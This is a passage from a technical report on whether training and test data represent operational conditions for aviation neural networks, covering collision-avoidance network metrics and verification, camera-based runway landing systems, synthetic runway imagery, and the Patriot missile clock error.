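D is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when a bin that should hold data has hardly any. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the team replaced each zero share with one in a million. With that replacement, an empty bin with a target share of 1% adds about 0.09 to D. Seven such bins would push D above 0.5, the team's failure threshold, even if the rest of the data matched well. The amount added depends on the replacement value the team chose. With one in a billion, each of these bins would add 0.16.

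The second measure, Cramér's V, removes the growth with sample size by dividing χ² by the number of rows:

V = √(χ² / n)

In the example with 1.97 million rows, V is about 0.01. The team rated values of V below 0.10 as excellent, values up to 0.20 as good, and values of 0.40 or more as a fail. For D, the limits for excellent and good were 0.05 and 0.15.

| Parameter | Bins filled | D | Published V | V from the formula above |
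|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) | 1.67 |
| VCAS own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) | 2.35 |
| VCAS time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) | 0.01 |
| HCAS distance | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.21 |
| HCAS bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) | 2.77 |
| HCAS relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) | 5.54 |
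| HCAS intruder speed | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.09 |
| HCAS time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) | 0.06 |

Relative altitude shows why counting filled bins isn't enough. The data filled 89.65% of the bins, but most of the rows were within 500 feet of zero, while the target was a broad bell curve reaching 2,800 feet either way. Most of the divergence came from altitude differences between a few hundred feet and about 2,000 feet, where the data had far fewer rows than it needed to match the target.

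For relative altitude, D was 1.04, a clear fail, but V was 0.17, which counts as good. Stefani and colleagues attribute the difference to empty bins, which inflate D. But the published V is doubtful. If the formula above gave 0.17, a developer could match the target perfectly by moving at most about 8% of the rows to other bins, which can't be right when the data are bunched within 500 feet and the target is spread over thousands.

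The published values fit a different formula, which also divides χ² by the number of bins minus one, and the paper's discussion describes such a division. The last column of the table gives the values without it. There, relative altitude scores 1.67, far into the failing range, and the same parameters fail on both D and V. The rating for distance in HCAS drops from excellent to moderate. The team took its thresholds from a scale devised for the undivided version, so they apply to the values in the last column.

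Relative altitude fails regardless of this, because the team's rule requires data in every bin before either measure counts, and at least one relative-altitude bin was empty.

### Who chooses the target

Both measures compare the data with a target distribution that somebody has to supply. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking it from real operations if possible, otherwise from reference simulations, then from a physical argument, and from expert judgement only as a last resort. Their demonstration relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions. For example, they assumed that an aircraft's vertical rate follows a bell curve because steady flight is common and extreme rates are rare.

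They concede that relative altitude and vertical rate failed partly because of these assumptions, since aircraft in real encounters tend to be close in altitude. The simulated data may therefore have resembled real traffic more than the target did. They suggest replacing the assumed targets with records from operational surveillance, such as radar, though the developer would then have to decide which country's records to use.

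Data from the wrong country can still pass, because the formulas for D and V don't include where the aircraft will fly. In the comparison by Espindle and colleagues, 60–75% of aircraft in American encounters were flying level, against 35–55% in European ones. Suppose a developer sets a target of 70% level flight from American radar and collects data with exactly that share. D and V are then both zero, and the data pass even if the customer is in France.

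With a European target of 45% instead, D would be 0.13, which is good by the DLR thresholds, and V would be 0.50, which is a fail. The team would reject the data because it requires both measures to be within tolerance, but a developer who used only D could accept them. Stefani and colleagues say that the thresholds are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits, and that developers would need stricter limits for the parameters that matter most to safety before using the method in a certification argument.

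The limits of the ODD can also change the result. Three DLR studies from 2026 use maximum altitude differences of 1,500, 2,800 and 8,000 feet for VCAS, which is reasonable for demonstrations that only illustrate a method. But rows within 500 feet of zero span a third of the narrowest range and a sixteenth of the widest. A developer whose data leave too many bins empty could therefore improve the score by declaring a smaller ODD, which would be misleading unless the system really did stay within the smaller range.

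Stefani and colleagues record the source and reasoning for each target, as they understand EASA to require. These records protect against a wrong target because they give reviewers information that the scores alone don't. For example, a reviewer in France could see that the level-flight figure came from American radar and object to it.

### Matching each variable but not the combination

Stefani and colleagues tested each parameter separately. Data can pass every such test and still have the wrong mix of combinations of parameter values. Suppose intruders always fly level and an encounter has two parameters: whether the intruder is above or below, and whether the aircraft with the collision-avoidance system is climbing or descending.

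| Encounter | Share in use | Share in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder above, own aircraft climbing | 40% | 10% |
| Intruder below, own aircraft descending | 40% | 10% |
| Intruder above, own aircraft descending | 10% | 40% |
| Intruder below, own aircraft climbing | 10% | 40% |

Both in use and in the data, the intruder is above the aircraft in half of the encounters, and the aircraft is climbing in half of them. D and V are therefore both zero when each parameter is tested separately. When the four combinations are tested together, D is 0.83 and V is 1.5, so the data clearly fail both tests.

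The encounters in the first two rows of the table are the dangerous ones, because the aircraft are converging. If the network gives wrong advice in 1% of these encounters and 0.01% of the others, its error rate is 0.21% on the test data and 0.80% in use, nearly four times as high.

The pairwise check in LM-16 wouldn't reveal the problem either, because all four combinations are present. It requires tests on each pair but doesn't specify how often each pair should occur. It also doesn't cover combinations of three. With three yes-or-no conditions, four tests can include every pair of values and still leave out half of the eight possible combinations. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't examine the joint distribution beyond individual parameters and pairs.

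The remedy of testing all combinations at once is hard to apply because the number of cells multiplies with each new parameter. Three parameters with 100 bins each make a million cells, so even 1.97 million rows would average only about two per cell.

### Counting the cells that no test has reached

In DLR's study of completeness, Stefani and colleagues divided the VCAS inputs into 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for the time to closest approach and nine for the previous advisory. These combine into 55,296,000 cells, and the researchers reduced that number by removing cells they considered irrelevant.

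They first fixed two of the inputs. The intruders in their simulations always flew level, so one bin was enough for the intruder's vertical rate. They also merged the nine previous advisories into one, reasoning that these keep the advice consistent and don't describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 192,000 cells.

Next they removed cells in which a collision seemed impossible or unlikely. Against a level intruder, an aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute can close an altitude gap only so fast. To come within 100 feet after τ seconds, it must start with a gap of no more than

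100 + (3,200 / 60) · τ feet

With ten seconds left, the team dropped cells with gaps larger than about 630 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, it kept the whole range up to 1,500 feet. It also dropped cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells, 60.2% fewer than 192,000.

The simulated data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.4%, and 2,001 of the 76,416, or 2.6%. The method requires data in all of them. It produces a list of the 74,415 cells without data, which engineers can use to create new simulations. Adding one row for each would enlarge the file by less than 4%, so in principle engineers could fill the gaps without changing the proportions in the rest of the data much.

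Stefani and colleagues say the reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety, but that holds only while intruders fly level. If an aircraft is 300 feet below an intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, the method drops this cell because the aircraft would be moving away from a level intruder. But if the intruder is descending at 2,500 feet per minute, the two will be within 100 feet of each other vertically in six seconds. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa was slightly less safe than TCAS in this kind of vertical chase. Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust the altitude limit for a manoeuvring intruder, and the rule about aircraft moving apart would also need to change.

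The network may still make errors in a cell that contains data. A cell counts as covered as soon as one simulated encounter passes through it, whether or not the network's advice was right. Even if someone checked the advice and found it correct, one success would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 95% elsewhere in the cell. Stefani and colleagues make a similar point with a model from software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if the program runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

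### Checking every input

Formal verification checks a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. An engineer specifies the range and a property, for example that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. A program then searches the range for an input that violates the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every value in the range, including those between test points.

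This is possible because many networks are built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the program fixes which units are passing numbers on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. A good program rules out most of these early, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

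*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reviews what researchers have achieved this way. The first program designed for the purpose, Reluplex, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Julian and Kochenderfer, who published HCAS and VCAS in 2019, added the aircraft's movement to the analysis. Analyses of this kind start from a set of possible positions, work out every advisory the network could give there, and calculate where the aircraft could go next. They repeat these steps to see whether any path ends in a near collision. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared several verification tools in 2023 and concluded that none could both settle every case and handle large networks. EASA calls formal methods promising but says current research limits them to "local evaluations".

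Proving a handful of properties also doesn't show that the advice is correct everywhere. A network could satisfy the property in the example above and still output a left turn where the table lists a right turn.

A safety net closes that gap by keeping part of the table. Engineers compare the network with the table, list every input on which the two disagree, along with the table's advisory, and install the list alongside the network. In flight, the system checks the list first. It uses the stored advisory if the current input is listed and the network's advisory if not.

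Damour and colleagues built the first one in 2021, for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network throughout each box. They then stored the boxes for which they couldn't confirm agreement. To keep the task manageable, they fixed the time to closest approach at zero and gave each aircraft one speed.

In 2026, the DLR engineers used a simpler method for HCAS and VCAS, checking the networks only at the individual points that make up the tables, about 2.2 million for HCAS and 36.5 million for VCAS. The HCAS networks matched the table on 99.65% of inputs and the VCAS networks on 97.77%. The engineers put the points that didn't match, roughly 7,500 for HCAS and 800,000 for VCAS, into the stored lists. The complete systems took up about 5 megabytes for HCAS and 223 for VCAS, compared with at least four gigabytes for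 a full table.

The engineers trained each network on the entire table and tested it on the same table. Developers normally keep test data separate to check how a network handles new inputs, but here the aim was to memorise the table.

This removes the problem of representativeness for one kind of error, in which the system disagrees with its table at one of the listed points. The rate of this error in the country of use is Σ Q(x) · e(x), where Q(x) is how often input x occurs there and e(x) is the chance of the error on that input. If e(x) is zero for every input, the sum is zero whatever the frequencies are. The sum does not measure the chance of a collision.

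### What the proofs leave untested

Real aircraft are rarely exactly at a listed point. The DLR system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value, while the original tables interpolate between neighbouring points. HCAS has 41 values for bearing over 360 degrees, about 9 degrees apart, and only eight for the time to closest approach, the last three being 30, 40 and 60 seconds. With 50 seconds left, the system has to use the advice for 40 or 60. The DLR proof doesn't show that the rounded advice is good, and the paper leaves the values between points to future work. The boxes used by Damour and colleagues covered values between points, within their narrower limits.

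The tables also cover much less than the operational standards. In the HCAS table both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standards allow up to 600 knots. The VCAS table stops at climbs and descents of 6,000 feet per minute, while the design maximum is 10,000. The DLR engineers estimate that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. They also write that testing on every possible scenario ensures accurate outputs "across real-world applications", which overstates results they describe elsewhere in the paper as a demonstration on a reduced system.

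A network that agrees with its table can still be wrong, because the table's advice depends on the engineers' model of how aircraft move and on the penalties they chose. ACAS Xa had trouble with vertical chases even though it used no neural network, and a network that copied its table perfectly would have copied that weakness too. EUROCONTROL needed a model of European traffic to find the problem.

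Proofs that include the movement of the aircraft cover more, but they hold only if the aircraft and pilots behave as the equations allow. If the equations assume that a pilot starts to climb within five seconds, the proof doesn't apply to one who takes ten or ignores the advice. Response times could differ between two airlines in the same country as easily as between two countries, and checking the network would not reveal this.

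The networks also depend on sensors for the other aircraft's position. The DLR design assumes European airspace of a class in which every aircraft broadcasts its position. Where some aircraft don't, the system would have to rely on less accurate measurements and could give the correct advice for the wrong position. In EUROCONTROL's runs with large surveillance errors, ACAS Xa did much worse than TCAS in one altitude band, although its table was the same as in every other run. A proof that a network matched that table would have been valid regardless of sensor accuracy.

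## Landing by camera at airports absent from the training data

Engineers could check the simplified collision-avoidance networks against a complete table because each network takes only five to seven numbers as input. A camera-based landing system has no such table. Even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and nobody can list every image a camera could capture of every runway in every season. Developers train the system on images of some runways and then need evidence that it will work at others.

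### From an image to a flight path

The Swiss company Daedalean built a camera-guided landing system and studied it with the FAA in 2020 and 2021. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe how it works. It guides small private aircraft by day and in good visibility, from two nautical miles before the runway to 0.3. A forward-facing camera takes six images a second, and the system processes them in five steps:

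1. A neural network finds the runway in the full image and draws a box around it. Ordinary software tracks the box from frame to frame.
2. The system cuts out an area three times the size of the box and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels.
3. A second network measures six quantities in the cut-out. They are the two coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if they continued, three angles, and the distance from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway.
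4. Ordinary geometry converts these six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.
5. A filter combines the result with earlier ones and a model of how aircraft descend. It then reports how far the aircraft is from the glide path, the straight line it should follow down.

One camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away, so step 4 also needs the runway's width, which comes from a database. For an aircraft at height h above the extended centreline of a runway of width w, the two edges appear to meet at an angle of roughly

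θ = 2 · arctan(w / 2h)

At 100 metres above a runway 30 metres wide, the angle is about 17°. If the width in the database is 10% too small, the calculated height and distance will also be 10% too small.

### What varies from one airport to the next

The geometry in step 4 is the same in every country, but the two networks learned from images of particular places. Balduzzi and colleagues list the conditions that could affect the networks, including the runway's dimensions and markings, the surrounding terrain, parallel runways, season, cloud, runway lights and the position of the sun. Some of these depend on location. For example, the sun climbs above 70° only in certain parts of the world, and the team had few images with the sun that high. They were not worried about this, because the sun affects the camera in practically the same way at 70° and 90°. They were more concerned about a lack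 of images showing runways wider than 50 metres, desert backgrounds and poor weather.

The operational design domain (ODD) excludes some of the difficult cases. Visibility must be at least 4 km, the sun must be more than 5° above the horizon, and the runway must have a hard surface with clearly visible markings. A snow-covered airport is outside the ODD until its runway markings are cleared. The team also chose quantities that correspond to standardised runway features so that the system could work at new runways.

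A network may still learn to use the surroundings, which are not standardised. To check for this, the team blurred parts of images from three airports and measured how much the output changed. Blurring the runway nearly always caused larger errors than blurring the background, although the network also relied on the horizon. In one approach to Buochs in Switzerland, the network relied less on the runway's corners and more on the area around them as the aircraft came closer.

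### The Florida flights

Daedalean trained the second network on over 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, along with 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained annotator needed about 20 seconds to mark the runway in each real image. The team collected about 20,000 of the real images specifically for a demonstration to the FAA, in the area of Florida where the system was going to fly.

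The demonstration on 31 March 2021 included 18 approaches over two flights. Most were at Sebastian Municipal Airport, where one runway had supplied 25 training approaches and another had supplied two. The training data contained nothing from Vero Beach Regional Airport, so the seven approaches there were the test of an unseen runway.

Five of the seven approaches went well, including one into severe sun glare. In the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance, which is safer than giving wrong guidance. On one of the successful approaches, the database had the wrong runway width, so the system slightly underestimated both distance and height, an error that more training images would not have prevented.

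Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The tracker in step 1 filters out false detections by requiring several detections in a row. If one frame in ten contained an independent false detection, five in a row would occur only about once in 100,000 tries. But a river that looks like a runway in every frame causes errors that aren't independent, so the filter fails. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute such mistakes mostly to a lack of data.

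With five successes in seven approaches, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 29% to 96%. All seven approaches were also at one airport, on the same coast where the team had just collected thousands of images. They provide little evidence of how the system would perform at an airport in another country.

Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance as a "major" failure if a pilot can see the runway and correct the approach, but as catastrophic in an autonomous aircraft, which could fly into the ground. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical system with more demanding safety requirements, which would steer an aircraft to the runway's centreline after touchdown. They write that existing certification standards may not be adequate for systems that use AI.

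### Errors on runways left out of training

Daedalean also measured the second network's errors on images held back from training, which it divided into groups of about 2,000. The table shows the error in one of the six quantities, the distance from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. The network outputs an uncertainty with each measurement, and about 68% of errors should fall within it.

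| Images held back | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded by 5% of images (pixels) | Errors within stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from approaches used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Other approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Other approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Other approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

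On the unseen runways, the median error was about 11 times as large as on random frames. The uncertainty the network reported was also too low, with only 27% of its errors falling within it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways.

The median error in the angle between the runway's edges was 0.4° on random frames and 1.7° on unseen runways. In the earlier example, with the aircraft at 100 metres, reading the angle 0.4° too small would put the calculated height about 2 metres too high, and reading it 1.7° too small would put it about 11 metres too high. The filter in step 5 can average out errors that vary randomly between frames, but not an error that stays in the same direction throughout an approach.

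An airport can be in the training data without being well covered. At Brno, the network had trained on other approaches to the same runway, yet only 28% of its errors fell within the stated uncertainty, about the same share as on unseen runways.

The figures come from an intermediate stage of training in 2021, so they can't be used to judge current products. Daedalean also used these images to compare versions of the network. Choosing a version by its score on a set of images tends to inflate that score, so the errors could have been larger on runways used for neither training nor comparison. Daedalean never labelled the separate test set that a certification project would need.

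### What the statistical bound assumes

EASA and Daedalean had already worked out how a developer might support claims about unseen images in two joint projects. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second project's report, reissues work completed in 2021. The projects proposed a development process meant to produce the statistical bound that EASA now asks for, under which the gap between measured and operational error has only a small probability δ of exceeding a margin ε.

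Balduzzi and colleagues consider two ways to calculate ε. One uses the complexity of the network, but for large networks it produces very weak guarantees. They cite a result that guaranteed an image classifier just over 5% accuracy when its measured accuracy was 65%. They therefore use the other method, which depends only on the number of test images. They divide each error by the uncertainty that the network reported and assume that the results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For n independent test images,

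ε = σ · √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for bell curves. Its value grows very slowly as δ shrinks. With σ set cautiously at 5, a million images and δ below one in 100 million, ε is about 0.029. The average error on all future images would then almost certainly be within 0.029 of the measured average, in units of the network's stated uncertainty.

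The team used the averages from the held-back images and assumed that a million new test images, which it had not collected, would give the same values. It calls this assumption optimistic. Collecting and annotating the new images would take about 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, then six weeks of work by 20 annotators.

The team also left out one runway where a lack of training data had probably caused clearly biased errors. Including it would have shifted the system's estimate of the glide path up or down. A customer at a new airport most needs the bound to cover this kind of runway.

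Even a million real images would not all have been independent, because the team found that errors remained correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. A million frames would then be worth only about 55,000 independent ones, and ε would rise from 0.029 to about 0.12. That is still small, but this estimate accounts only for similarity between neighbouring frames, and images of the same airport also resemble each other from one flight to the next.

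For a claim about new airports, the relevant sample size is the number of airports. Even if the 14 in Daedalean's data had been drawn at random from the world's airports, and the system had worked at all of them, it could still fail at up to 19% of the others, at 95% confidence. The 14 were not chosen at random, so even this limit is too optimistic. Cima and colleagues also consider it essential that the inputs match the development data, and they recommend checking this during flight.

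### Checking images during flight

Out-of-distribution detection is a check during use that flags inputs unlike the training data. Daedalean designed three such checks for its second network.

The first check uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to confirm roughly that the aircraft is in the region where the system is supposed to work. The second measures properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and rejects it if any is outside a set range. Both are ordinary software. They can reject a dark image, but a bright, sharp image of an unfamiliar runway will pass.

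The third check uses disagreement between networks. The system runs four versions of the second network, which have the same design but started training from different random numbers. On familiar images they should give similar answers, while on unfamiliar ones they may diverge. If version i gives the answer gᵢ with variance vᵢ (the square of its stated uncertainty), and the average answer is ḡ, the total variance is

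V = ¼ Σ vᵢ + ¼ Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

Suppose each version gives a variance of 1. The total variance is 1.5 if their predictions are 49, 50, 50 and 51, but 80.5 if they are 40, 43, 55 and 62. The system calculates the total variance for all six quantities together, divides by the typical values from training to get a single score, and rejects the image if the score exceeds a cut-off.

Daedalean tested the third check on valid runway images and on cut-outs without a runway, which the first network had produced by mistake in flight. It reported precision of 0.986 and recall of 0.964 at the chosen cut-off. Balduzzi and colleagues are inconsistent about which images count as positive, but the figures make sense only if the valid runway images do. On that reading, the check wrongly rejected 3.6% of valid images, and 1.4% of the images it accepted contained no runway. At a higher cut-off, it wrongly rejected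 0.9% of valid images, but 12.4% of the images it accepted contained no runway. The share of all runway-free images that the check accepted can't be calculated without knowing how many images of each kind were in the test.

These are good results for recognising that a runway is missing, but recognising an unfamiliar runway is a different problem. The test seems to have counted images from the unseen runways as valid, so accepting them was the correct result. If the test used all six groups of held-back images in equal numbers, one-sixth of those images came from the unseen runways. Even if every false alarm had been on one of them, the check would have accepted at least 78% of the images from the unseen runways, where the median error was 11 times as large.

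The check may miss errors at a new airport. It relies partly on the network's reported uncertainty, which was low on unseen runways, and partly on disagreement between four networks, which may make the same mistake because they learned from the same images. Combining the four networks increases the reported uncertainty, so the check may perform somewhat better than the table for unseen runways suggests. The Florida flights provide no evidence about this because the team had not finished the check in time and left it switched off.

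### From 14 airports to 260

Collecting real images is expensive, so researchers have used satellite pictures and flight simulators to cover more airports. In 2023, French researchers released LARD, a public data set of runway images generated with Google Earth, along with a smaller set of real landing footage. They kept difficult real images in a separate group. LARD covered only airports with a single runway, so it had no examples of the situation that confused Daedalean's system at Vero Beach. Airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

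*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LARD, includes airports with several runways. The team started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because the satellite images were too poor. For the remaining 260, they produced about 110,000 images using three sources of satellite imagery (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). They used about half of the airports for training and kept the rest for testing, so no test runway had appeared in training.

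They trained several networks to do only the first step, which is to find the runway and draw a box around it. The usual measure for this is average precision, which is high when a network finds most runways with few false detections. When a box only had to overlap the true one by half, a network trained on images within the ODD scored 97 out of 100 at the test airports. On the standard measure, which averages over stricter overlap requirements, it scored 70. A loose box may be enough for a system like Daedalean's, which enlarges the box before measuring anything.

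This is encouraging evidence about new airports, and the sample of about 130 test airports is much larger than 14. If a system worked at all 130 and they were a random sample, it would fail at no more than about 2.3% of other airports, at 95% confidence. But busy airports with good satellite images are not a random sample. Small airports may have different markings, and LARD 2.0 excludes runways without the usual row of stripes at the near end. Bougacha and colleagues also give no comparable score for the training airports, so their results don't show how much performance fell at new ones.

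A separate experiment tested images from just outside the ODD, for example with the aircraft slightly too far to one side. A network trained only on images from within the ODD detected 57% of the runways, while one also trained on images from just outside it detected 95%. Developers who expect a customer to fly near the ODD's limits can therefore improve detection considerably by also collecting data from slightly beyond them.

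All of these tests used synthetic images of daylight scenes in good weather. Some of the tools can't produce night scenes or bad weather, so the team left both out to keep the comparison fair.

### Whether synthetic images close the gap

Synthetic images can add airports, weather and lighting that a developer has never photographed, and each one comes with the runway's exact position. They also introduce their own distribution shift, because a simulated runway doesn't look exactly like one recorded by a camera.

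LARD 2.0 makes this shift visible by using all five tools to draw the same planned approaches to the same runways. When a network trained on one tool's images did worse on another's, most of the difference must therefore have come from how the tools draw. A network trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all the others. Networks trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the ground, transferred well to each other but less well to tools with three-dimensional scenery. Training on all five produced the best average result. This makes a network less dependent on one tool's style, but real camera images could still differ from those of all five tools.

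Altering real images can cause a shift too. Daedalean randomly rotated its training images to add variety, but pilots usually approach a runway with the wings level. As a result, the network made a small but systematic error on level images.

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), some of them from Airbus, used real images to test networks trained with synthetic ones. They had 1,000 real training images from 19 American airports, all taken by day, and used the flight simulator X-Plane to generate 10,000 synthetic ones from 199 airports worldwide. They tested the networks on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight American airports that were absent from all the training data. At night, lights outline the runway and its usual colours and texture disappear.

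| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day only | 59.0 | not reported |
| Real and synthetic, day only | 65.3 | not reported |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real by day, synthetic by day and night | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| The same, with extra training to align the two kinds | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The scores are average precision out of 100, on the stricter standard measure. By day, the synthetic set did no better than the real one, even though it had ten times as many images and airports. The extra variety may only have made up for the shift from simulator to camera. Combining the two sets raised the score by about seven points.

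At night, the network trained on real daytime images nearly failed. Adding synthetic night images to the training data almost tripled its score. Some of the gain could have come from the extra synthetic airports, since the researchers didn't report a night score for a network trained with those airports but without night images. The airports seem unlikely to explain much of the gain, though, because adding them alone made almost no difference by day.

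The best night score was still about 24 points below the best daytime score. The gap may partly reflect how hard night images are, but the networks were also trained without any real night images. The extra training to make the network treat real and synthetic runways alike raised the night score by less than half a point, which is too little to mean much with 200 test images.

Synthetic images therefore reduced the gap for a condition that the real data lacked, but did not close it, and the researchers needed real night images to measure what remained. They could do this only for the United States because all the real images, for training and testing, came from American airports, while the synthetic images covered airports around the world.

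## The Patriot air-defence system in Saudi Arabia and Iraq

Tests revealed the landing systems' weaknesses before anyone relied on them, but the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, was already in service when it failed in conditions it was not designed for. In Saudi Arabia in 1991, a Patriot battery did not fire at an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. During the Iraq war in 2003, another battery shot down a British aircraft over Kuwait, killing both crew members.

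Patriot's software followed rules that programmers wrote and did not learn from data, so neither failure came from an unrepresentative training set. The two cases are directly relevant to design assumptions, but they apply to training data only by analogy. The analogy is worth testing because people who write rules, like people who collect training data, must make assumptions about where and how a system will be used.

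### From Europe to Saudi Arabia

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described the 1991 failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The Army originally wanted Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 mph). A battery would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours at each site.

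In Saudi Arabia, Patriot batteries generally stayed in fixed positions. Their targets were Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about Mach 5 (3,750 mph). Patriot had never been used against Scuds before. An operational design domain (ODD) for the original system would surely have included target speed. It might well have left out the hours since the last restart, because running time describes neither the target nor the surroundings.

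When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the radar will next detect the object and calculates an area around that point, called the range gate. The system ignores everything outside the gate. If the object appears inside, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The predicted position is roughly the last position plus the object's speed multiplied by the elapsed time, so an error in the elapsed time moves the gate by that error multiplied by the object's speed.

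### How the clock error grew

The error in the elapsed time began with the number 0.1:

1. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. After 100 hours the count was 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000.
2. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, which never ends, just as one-third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest.
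3. The stored value was too small by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095, as *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* also calculates.
4. Over 3,600,000 counts, the shortfall came to about 0.34 seconds.

This alone doesn't explain the failure, as Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the system started. If both clock readings are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. With pulses a second apart, that error would misplace a Scud by about two millimetres.

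To adapt Patriot to ballistic missiles, programmers added a routine that converted the clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the full 0.34 seconds remained in the result.

The first three columns below come from GAO. The last column applies the same clock error to an aircraft flying at the speed Patriot was designed for.

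| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Gate shift for a Scud (metres) | Gate shift for an aircraft at 1,500 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 46 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 110 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 166 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 230 |

The gate shifts GAO reports imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the 3,750 mph it gives elsewhere. At the lower speed, the gate would shift by about 575 metres after 100 hours. At either speed, the missile would be far outside the gate, because Patriot loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half, which happens after about 20 hours.

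Running time mattered more than the target's speed. Restarting the system every four hours would have kept the gate's shift under 30 metres, even for a Scud. Without restarts, the system would still have failed to track aircraft after about 60 hours, assuming a gate of the same size.

### A warning from Israel

The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the deaths. On 11 February 1991, the Army office responsible for Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared that the devices might shut the system down.

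The shift grows in proportion to time, so a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials didn't use the data to work this out. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. The Israeli running times did not represent everyone's, as the officials thought, but the battery at Dhahran was running for far longer.

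The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds, but the crews had no reason to think they needed to do it.

On 25 February, the battery protecting Dhahran Air Base had been running for over 100 hours. It could not track an incoming Scud and did not fire, and the Scud hit an Army barracks. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

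With a correct clock, the battery could have fired but might still have missed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9% of Patriot engagements.

### The Tornado and the worldwide list of missiles

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

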